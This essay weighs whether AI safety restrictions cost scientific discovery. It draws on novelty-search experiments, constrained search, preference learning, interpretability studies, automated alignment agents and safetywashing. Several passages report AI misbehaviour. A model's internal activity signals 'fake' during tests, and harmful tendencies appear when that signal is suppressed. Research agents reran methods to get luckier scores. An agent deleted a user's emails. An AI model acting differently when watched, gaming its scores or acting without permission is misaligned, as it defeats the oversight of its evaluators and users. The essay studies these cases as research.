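Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made "paradigm" a common word, gave the best reply to complaints about a shared agenda. He delivered his 1959 lecture, *The Essential Tension*, at a conference on creativity whose participants tended to praise scientists for free and unconventional thinking. Kuhn agreed that science needs such thinking but argued that it also needs the opposite. Most scientists spend their careers on problems their colleagues already recognise, using methods they learned from textbooks, and he thought this was why science advances so quickly.

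Kuhn's example was the study of light. Before Newton, many schools held different views about what light was, and each writer had to start again from the foundations. These writers had plenty of original ideas, but Kuhn thought they made little progress compared with later scientists who shared a theory. Agreement let the later scientists stop arguing about first principles and work on details. It also helped them find where the theory was wrong, because people notice a strange result only when they know precisely what to expect. Kuhn thought successful scientists had to both work within a tradition and be willing to break with it.

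Safety researchers can make a good case for sharing models and methods. Two hundred people who study the same models with similar methods can check one another's results and notice when one doesn't fit. They would have far more variety if each pursued a private theory, but they might learn much less. Wentworth accepts part of this argument. He had hoped that alignment would settle on a paradigm, and he complains that most of the field settled on the wrong one.

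But Kuhn was describing agreement that scientists reached because a theory had succeeded. Newton's followers could point to what his work explained. Alignment researchers have no comparable achievement to unite them, so fellowships and grants could lead them to agree before any theory has succeeded. Such an agenda would have the drawbacks Kuhn accepted, including the loss of unconventional people, without the same assurance of progress.

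One sign of a healthy research tradition is that researchers abandon popular approaches when the results disappoint them, and there is some evidence that safety researchers do this. Google DeepMind has cut back part of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the field's most fashionable subject, according to Transformer. The largest safety topic at the big conferences until 2022 was defending models against inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability then overtook it, and work on deception and dangerous abilities grew from almost nothing. A field with a completely fixed agenda would not have changed this much in seven years, although a few influential groups could have led each of these shifts.

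Funders can support both shared problems and unusual ones. A donor could put nine-tenths of its money into established lines of work and reserve the rest for applicants whom nobody in the network can vouch for, with reviewers from other fields assessing them. Most of those projects would probably fail, as most unconventional ideas do. But comparing them with the donor's ordinary grants after a few years would give better evidence of whether the agenda excludes good ideas than any count of papers.

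## Control and creativity in systems that search for new ideas

Computer scientists can measure how a restriction affects a search algorithm, a program that produces candidate solutions, tests them and uses the results to produce more. They can run it dozens of times with the restriction and dozens of times without, then count the successes. The problems are simple, such as getting a simulated robot through a maze, but the experiments measure an effect that people arguing about research policy usually have to guess, because nobody can rerun the history of a research field without one of its restrictions.

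Unlike most search algorithms, open-ended search has no fixed goal and keeps producing new and varied results, as biological evolution does. Novelty search is one of the simplest versions.

### How novelty search works

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) addresses a problem called deception. A goal-seeking algorithm scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal and keeps the best. This fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. The paper's example is a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which seems to take you further from getting free.

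Novelty search replaces the score for progress with a score for being different. It has four steps.

1. The program describes what each candidate did in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. It compares the candidate with the rest of the current population and with an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the *k* nearest of these, or (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*.
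3. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate goes into the archive.
4. The program selects the candidates with the highest scores, makes altered copies of them, and starts again.

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, and one that stops 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. The program copies the second robot, even if it stopped further from the exit. It checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to end the search.

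Novelty search is less aimless than it sounds, because in a limited space the easy novelties run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and after that it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. Lehman and Stanley also started with very small neural networks and let them grow, so simple behaviours tended to come before complicated ones.

People still guide the search because they have to decide what counts as different. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) points out that this decision often requires knowing which features of behaviour matter for the task.

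### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a robot through two mazes, both with dead ends close to the exit. They used the same algorithm and settings and changed only what it rewarded: novelty, closeness to the exit, or nothing, in which case it selected networks at random. They later removed two outer walls from the harder maze. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

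| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and goal-seeking about 56,000. In the hard maze, goal-seeking did no better than random selection. When the task was to make a two-legged robot walk, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.0 metres on average over 50 runs of each method, compared with 2.9 metres for goal-seeking.

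The goal-seeking program used a poor measure of progress, its distance to the exit. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) notes that this measure does not account for the walls. Measuring distance along the corridors would have kept the program from getting stuck in the dead ends, but the experimenters would have needed to know the route already to supply that measure. The mazes therefore show that a plausible measure of progress can be useless, but they do not show that goals are harmful.

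Novelty search has limits too. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley ran each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than goal-seeking, but no method reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares. They warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply "better".

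### The argument against fixed objectives

Lehman and Stanley draw a much wider lesson, which they later expanded into the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They propose that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The discoveries that lead to a great invention often look nothing like it, so anyone who supports only work that resembles the invention will reject the steps it depends on. They think mathematics, art and technology keep advancing partly because these fields have no single final goal. Polanyi had defended undirected inquiry in science on similar grounds.

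Their best evidence from outside the mazes is Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A user picks an appealing image, the site produces variations on it, and other users can continue from any published result. Users ended up with recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the images immediately before these usually looked like something else. People who set out to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. When researchers gave the same algorithm some of the finished pictures as targets, it could not effectively reproduce them.

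That last result is striking because the targets were certainly reachable. But people guided Picbreeder's search, choosing the next image at every step based on what looked promising. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes novelty as a stand-in for that human sense of what is interesting. Fixed goals also sometimes work. NASA was told to land people on the Moon and did so, helped by rocketry that engineers had already largely developed. The argument against fixed goals is strongest when the goal is so distant that nobody knows the intermediate steps.

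This argument is about objectives, so a critic of AI safety can't automatically apply it to limits. A funder who supports only projects that seem likely to prevent human extinction has set an objective, and may well miss the odd-looking idea that would have helped most. A rule against growing one particular virus is a limit, and it leaves researchers free to pursue everything else. It does harm only if the forbidden work is needed to discover something valuable.

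### Indirect control

Joel Lehman has also worked on making open-ended search safe. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting AI agents themselves pursue. In ordinary machine learning the first two are close, since a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer rewards something like survival or novelty and hopes for useful results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds.

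Their main example is evolution, treated for the sake of argument as an attempt to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but humans developed desires of their own, and they use birth control, write music and worry about justice. Much of what people value comes from this departure from what evolution rewarded. Safety researchers usually try to prevent that kind of departure. If they succeeded completely with an open-ended system, they might remove the surprises that were the reason for building it.

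The analogy also gives reason for caution, because a system that departs from its designer's wishes may not produce anything as good as music and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues recognize this and give mixed examples of past attempts at control. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

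Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, while in the other a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The open society seems likely to spread knowledge of weapons, and the controlled one seems likely to progress slowly. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is unclear how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk, and they make few confident recommendations.

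One of their proposals, selective discovery, would at least provide a way to measure the problem. The goal is to find good candidates without ever testing a catastrophic one. In a simple version, a program would have to find as many new ways as possible to move through a maze without testing a single robot that hits a wall. Comparing its results with those of an unrestricted program would show how much caution limits discovery in that maze.

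### Proposed constraints and what they cost

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers must deal with the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it on a large scale. An open-ended system is never finished, so developers can't wait until it is finished to test it for safety, as they usually do. Sheth and colleagues define a result as acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what an observer knows at the time, is no more than a threshold ε. A system can pass this test today and produce something above the threshold next month. Its past results are a poor guide to its future ones because it is designed to produce results that are hard to predict.

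They suggest several kinds of constraint, each of which has a cost.

| Constraint | How it works | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near known safe behaviour | The system explores only within a set distance of behaviour already judged safe | Rules out the most unusual candidates, including harmless ones |
| Complexity or novelty budget | Each result may differ from the last by only a limited amount | Turns one large jump into many small steps, each of which needs checking |
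| Fixed rules | The system, or another AI model, checks candidates against principles that always apply | Misses harms nobody foresaw and may reject safe candidates by mistake |

Sheth and colleagues argue, without testing it, that speed, novelty and safety trade off against each other, so that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This claim is too strong, because a wasteful search can improve on all three at once if a constraint keeps it away from areas that are both dangerous and useless. The claim would be true of a system that was already as efficient as it could be.

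Their examples of trouble also differ from open-ended discovery. In one, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. That is a real failure in a long-running system, but the agent was doing a chore rather than searching for anything new.

It is not entirely clear how much they want to restrict. They say the risks must be addressed before further development, but in reply to critics they deny that development should be broadly constrained. They favor looser limits for art and games and tighter ones for robotics and drug discovery. That is sensible, though drug discovery is also where missing a result could do the most harm.

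### How a harm limit can block a safe discovery

Constrained novelty search can be written in one line. If ρ(*x*) is the novelty of a candidate *x* and *h*(*x*) is its expected harm, the program should

maximise ρ(*x*) subject to *h*(*x*) ≤ ε.

The important drawback of the limit is easy to miss. For example, a hypothetical program looks for drugs by altering one molecule at a time, and it can alter only molecules it has already tested.

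| Molecule | Made by altering | Harm from testing it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (starting point) | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 3 |
| C | A | 4 | 0 |
| D | C | 2 | 10 |
| E | C | 9 | 0 |

With a limit of 3, the program tests A and B and stops. D is the best drug in the table and is safe enough to pass, but the program never finds it because the only route to D goes through C, which exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5, the program tests C, reaches D and still avoids E. Removing the limit would add only E, which is dangerous and useless.

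So the value lost by tightening a limit can jump. Tightening it from 8 to 5 loses nothing here, while tightening it from 5 to 3 loses most of the value. A safety board can't predict this, because if it knew what was behind C, it would not need to search.

A program that rewarded only usefulness would probably have missed D as well, since C is useless in itself. The limit most harms searchers who would have explored C, so critics have a reason to worry most about exploratory research.

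The problem can be avoided without accepting more harm. The program might find another route to D, or the experimenters might test C in a simulation or a sealed laboratory, where it scores 2 instead of 4. A limit on what researchers release would also leave the path to D open, because they could study C and publish only D.

### When constraints help

Limiting a search can increase what it finds in the time available, although it can never add to what the search could eventually find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs are good, and a team has time to test 100 chosen at random. On average, it would find one good design. If a rule excludes 800 designs, including five of the good ones, the team would test 100 of the remaining 200 and find an average of 2.5 good designs. If the rule instead excludes nine of the good ones, the average falls to 0.5. With time to test everything, the team would find more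 good designs without either rule.

Novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when walls enclosed it, but in only 5 of 100 when two of those walls were missing. Without them, robots could score well by rolling in slightly different directions across the empty space outside, which taught them nothing about the maze.

An experimenter can impose a similar limit by rule. In minimal-criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, a candidate gets credit for being different only if it meets a basic requirement. They took the idea from evolution, where an organism can live in almost any way so long as it reproduces. They report that restricting what counts as novel can speed up a search when much of the space is uninteresting. Some early candidates must be able to meet the requirement, or the program has nothing to choose between.

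Game designers face this problem when they use a program to invent maps, because most random maps are unplayable. *Constrained Novelty Search*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, studied how to explore a space that such requirements divide into usable and unusable parts. An unplayable map may be one change away from an excellent one, so throwing away every unplayable map can lose good designs. An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, tested programs that keep the unplayable maps in a separate population and continue to breed from them. Under certain conditions, these programs produced larger and more varied sets of playable maps than existing methods did. In the drug example, this amounts to keeping C in the laboratory so that somebody can get from it to D. A game designer can keep unplayable maps safely because they can't hurt anyone.

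*Generating Angry Birds-Like Levels with Domino Effects Using Constrained Novelty Search* (2020) applied the method to a game in which one shot has to set off a chain reaction. The levels had a more varied mix of blocks than those from the researchers' previous program and met both playability requirements. This shows that variety and strict requirements are compatible, but not that the requirements caused the variety, since the two programs differed in other ways.

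### Keeping fewer records

The archive is the closest thing in novelty search to a scientific literature, because the program uses it to check what has already been tried. Lehman and Stanley degraded this record in three experiments in the hard maze, although they were interested in computing requirements, not secrecy.

They first capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest. The program solved the maze in all 40 runs and was not significantly slower. They then made the records less precise by dividing the maze into squares and treating robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This made little difference until the squares were very large. With only 16 squares, the program took about three times as long as usual, but it still did far better than goal-seeking.

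The third experiment recorded only how far each robot finished from the exit, and the program solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot halfway along the correct route can be the same distance from the exit, so a robot that had made useful progress could get the same record as earlier robots that had got stuck.

The kind of information missing from the records therefore mattered more than the amount. If the same is true of science, a laboratory that publishes only an outline of a result may do little harm to other researchers, as long as they can still see from the outline that it found something new. These experiments are only suggestive, because a single program had all the records, so they didn't test what happens when some researchers can read a result and others can't.

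### Constraints on human creativity

Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, reviewed research on people, drawn from management, marketing, organisational behaviour and other fields. They found the research fragmented and its results conflicting, and tried to explain the conflict by separating kinds of constraint and the ways each affects people. IEDP's *Contrary to conventional wisdom some level of constraint helps drive innovation*, a summary for managers, gives examples: a small budget limits what goes into a project, daily meetings limit how people work, and early feedback from customers limits what comes out.

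In a *Harvard Business Review* article the same year, Acar and colleagues concluded that moderate constraints tend to help creativity and severe ones stifle it. People find it hard to start from a blank page, and a restriction can stop them from settling for their first idea. But *Organizing Creativity*, which covers much of the same material, calls the findings mixed and inconclusive.

These studies mostly concern limits on money, time or design. A designer with half the budget can look for a cheaper way to reach the same goal, but if a rule forbids biologists to work on the virus they study, they may have no other way to answer their question. So the claim that constraints make people creative is a poor defence of safety rules, except where researchers can follow the rule and still answer their question.

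### From mazes to science

Limits hinder scientists less than they hinder maze robots, because scientists can reason about steps they haven't taken. A chemist might work out that D should exist without making C. Scientists also work under different rules, so a path closed to one laboratory may be open to another. That protection disappears if every laboratory and AI company adopts the same rule.

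The mazes differ from science in other ways that favour free exploration. Testing a robot takes a fraction of a second, and a bad one does no damage. The program can also detect when it has reached the exit, while scientists can take decades to see that a result is important. Novelty is a much worse guide in science than in a maze, because the number of original but worthless hypotheses is unlimited. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes that people help to steer it.

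The experiments apply more directly to AI systems that do research, because some of them are search algorithms. FunSearch, built by Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs, keeps the ones that score well and has the model improve on them. According to Sheth and colleagues, it needed about a million attempts to find a better rule for packing items into bins. It has a fixed goal but keeps several separate populations of programs for variety, so it combines the two approaches that Lehman and Stanley compared. A bad packing rule is harmless, so there is no reason to limit what FunSearch tests. The drug example becomes relevant when a system can order chemicals or run code on other people's computers.

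Developers could measure how much a limit hinders such a system by running it many times on the same problem, with and without the limit. This would help measure lost discoveries, which the studies of Fable 5 and other models did not count when they counted refused requests. Developers would have to choose the problem carefully, though, because a limit on virology will not affect a test on packing bins, and the problems on which it might greatly hinder the system are dangerous to run without it.

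## What safety research has contributed to discovery

Defenders of AI safety also claim that the field has made its own discoveries. To credit a result to safety research, they need to show that a question about harm prompted the work and that someone has used the result. They also need to consider how soon others would have found it anyway.

### Learning from human preferences

The most widely used result concerns how to give an AI system a goal that nobody can write down. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to supply a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula will probably leave something out, and the robot may then score highly without doing what its owner wants. The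 paper links this problem to concerns that AI systems could have objectives that conflict with human values.

The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, had people compare examples of behaviour.

1. A person watches two video clips of the system, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system trains to get as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare.

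If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). For rewards of 3 and 2, that is 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the figure to 71 per cent.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. On some tasks, systems trained on human choices did better than systems trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that people may give more helpful guidance along the way, which the goal-seeking program lacked in the maze experiments.

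In 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. It reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, followed later that year. Other developers also adopted the approach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, and that a later open model, Tülu 3, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Scientists who use a chatbot to plan an experiment are therefore probably benefiting from work that began with a safety question.

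Others would probably have developed the method eventually. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of research on learning from ratings and rankings, as well as the picture-breeding website Picbreeder, and say their basic approach is the same as that of two earlier papers. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and much more complicated behaviour. Companies would have had a strong commercial reason to do the same once they wanted to sell chatbots, but nobody knows how much later that would have been.

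### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Interpretability research may also let people learn what a model has worked out for itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have.

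The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. They compared the activity along the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with the activity along a worse sequence, and searched for the simplest direction that consistently separated the two. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned it. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. A check against human games eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100.

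Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle had missed the idea and moved the bishop straight to a safer square.

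Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group studied other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

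The aim was to extend human knowledge, not to reduce harm, so safety research deserves only indirect credit, for the methods it shares with this work. Chess players had also learned from AlphaZero without looking inside it, by studying its games and noticing habits such as advancing pawns at the edge of the board.

### Looking inside biological models

Sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers helped develop for language models, are now common in biology. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people may be able to recognise. It turns the activity *x* into a list of feature strengths *h*, nearly all of them zero, and then approximates *x* as D*h* + *b*, where each column of D represents one feature and *b* is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time.

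*PairSAE* (2026) traces the underlying mathematics to 1997 work on vision by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Interpretability researchers adapted it to language models, and others have since applied it to models of proteins and DNA. The work on language models gave biologists a tested method, though they could have taken the mathematics directly from neuroscience.

Most of what sparse autoencoders have found in biological models so far was already known to biologists. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, found features that correspond to binding motifs, short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to control genes. This is good evidence that the tool works, but it does not add much to biology. *Genome-Factory* (2025) describes its own sparse autoencoder as an initial step, not a fully validated discovery tool. *Sparse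 autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two single-cell models and found little about how genes regulate one another.

The boldest claim of a new finding comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In January 2026 it examined Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features, all closely related to fragment length, accounted for most of the model's success. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical change to DNA, to matter most.

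They then built simple classifiers and tested them on 25 people from a separate study. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
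| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that length could reflect how the samples were collected, and says it has not established a biological mechanism. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the fragment-length result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but it is too early to call it major.

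Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so somebody might well have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway. Interpretability provided a reason to try it before the many other possibilities, which could save a laboratory years if the result holds up in larger studies.

### A workspace inside a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, had a clearer safety purpose. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words the model might later produce.

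The lens measures how a small change in the activity *h* at one layer affects the activity at the final layer, now and later in the text. It averages this effect over positions in the text and 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer).

The researchers multiply the model's current activity by *J*, then apply the model's usual final step for choosing words to get a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", although the model wrote neither.

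This is useful for safety testing because a model may behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested. During some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding activity, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that an evaluator reading only its original answers would have missed.

The study also bears on global workspace theory, the theory that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small set of a language model's internal representations has some of the same functions. The model could report these representations and use them to reason. When they were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers do not claim that language models reproduce the whole structure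 the theory describes, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that much of the work was inspired by a model of the brain developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before publication. Anthropic's report changed during that period, partly in response to their questions. This safety project increased exchange between AI research and neuroscience, which might otherwise have had little contact.

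The lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, and other researchers can use it on open models, so someone outside Anthropic could have invented it. But they could not have examined Claude's internal activity without Anthropic's permission. It is too early to know whether neuroscientists will learn anything about the brain from the results.

### Automated alignment researchers

Safety researchers are also testing new ways of doing research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether AI agents could help safety work keep pace with AI models. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a larger test in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

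For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and posted their results to a shared forum. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and could not change the paper after seeing the result, much as scientists sometimes register their hypotheses in advance. A monitor rejected code that used test data or copied a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained models, partly on a test the agents never saw.

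On that hidden test, the leading method improved the model for all ten faults. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Anthropic says that for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

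Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average.

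Anthropic's claim that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities is stronger than its evidence supports. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test would usually have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

One small experiment within the study bears directly on free exchange. When the agents could not read one another's results, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. In both cases, the agents lost more than a quarter of their progress. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so chance could explain the differences, but repeating the experiment would be inexpensive. It would test how much researchers lose when they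 can't read one another's results, which the maze experiments did not.

Even with sharing, 98 per cent of the agents' methods on sycophancy followed one established approach. When the researchers required more novelty, the resulting method did much better in an open-ended audit for power-seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

Companies had commercial reasons to automate research anyway, and FunSearch was already searching for new programs. The safety researchers' more distinctive contribution may be their controls, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Human scientists do this too, and journals could use similar checks. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) released a related agent as open source, so other researchers can test and adapt it.

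### Safetywashing

These examples raise the question of how much safety research differs from ordinary AI research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They tested how easily this could happen by comparing models' safety test scores with their general capability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into one capability score per model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and −100 per cent means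 it is reversed.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
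| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, a test of alignment with human preferences, measured capability at least as well as a typical capability test, which had an average correlation of only 67.5 per cent with the other capability tests.

The correlations between models' scores on capability and safety tests weaken the claim that safety and capability research conflict. If a more capable model is usually also more truthful and better at giving people what they want, researchers pursuing those goals are not holding AI back. But the correlations do not prove that safety research makes models more capable, since larger models trained with more computing power probably do better on both kinds of test.

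The findings also make it harder for defenders to claim credit for safety research. Ren and colleagues argue that work by safety teams is often labeled safety research by default, and that researchers may use the label to attract grants. Some of the field's contributions may therefore be ordinary AI research under another name. For example, GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, was intended to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but its scores mostly track general capability.

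Safety and capability do conflict where the correlations are negative. More capable models contain more knowledge about biological weapons, so making them safer in this respect means removing that knowledge or blocking access to it. Safety measures of this kind prevented biologists from using Fable 5.

### When a contribution is also a danger

Some people concerned about AI safety would see the field's usefulness as a reason to worry. Ren and colleagues argue that because people prefer intelligent assistants, training a model to satisfy human preferences may simply make it more capable. Research on supervising superhuman AI may likewise solve a problem that would otherwise have slowed its development. Preference learning also helped turn text predictors into popular products, which gave companies more reason to race. If Bostrom is right, racing leaves careful developers less time to make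 their systems safe.

This objection is also an argument for withholding safety research. A safety researcher who finds a better way to train models may have a reason to keep it private, and the debate over publishing interpretability results arises from the same worry. The argument gets stronger as safety research contributes more to discovery in AI.

Defenders of safety research can reply that other people would soon have made the same discoveries, but this reduces the field's credit as well as its blame. If safety research brought preference learning two years early, the field is responsible for two years of better chatbots and faster competition, and its defenders can't count the benefits over a longer period than the harms.

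A more promising answer is to favour work that improves safety much more than capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety test report its correlation with capability. They also found that researchers could not reliably predict these correlations by reasoning alone, so a laboratory would need to run experiments before deciding what to withhold. Even then, it could miss the most important effects. In 2017, researchers used preference learning to train simulated robots and play Atari games, and a reviewer would have had little reason to expect that it would later help produce ChatGPT.

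## What restrictions did to discovery in other sciences

Researchers have counted the requests that AI models refuse and the papers that ethics reviewers flag, but not the discoveries that scientists failed to make as a result. Economists have come closer to measuring such losses in other sciences. Governments have sometimes restricted one group of scientists and left a similar group alone, and the second group gives some idea of what the first would have done without the restriction. The motives for these restrictions ranged from religious objections to war, and only some involved safety. But scientists lose access to a tool or a source of knowledge whatever the motive, so all of these cases are useful for estimating lost discoveries.

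### Stem cells and federal money

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroyed embryos. They could still create new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants for the existing lines had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

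*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells. It compared them with research that built on early papers about RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and laboratories could not easily switch between them.

The method is called difference-in-differences, and an example with invented numbers makes it easier to follow. Suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference before the policy. Afterwards, Americans publish 120 on stem cells and foreigners publish 240, while each group publishes 300 on RNA interference. Americans kept pace in RNA interference, which the policy did not restrict, so without the policy they would probably have kept pace in stem cells too and published 240 papers.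 Their stem-cell output is therefore 50 per cent below the expected level, although it grew by 20 per cent.

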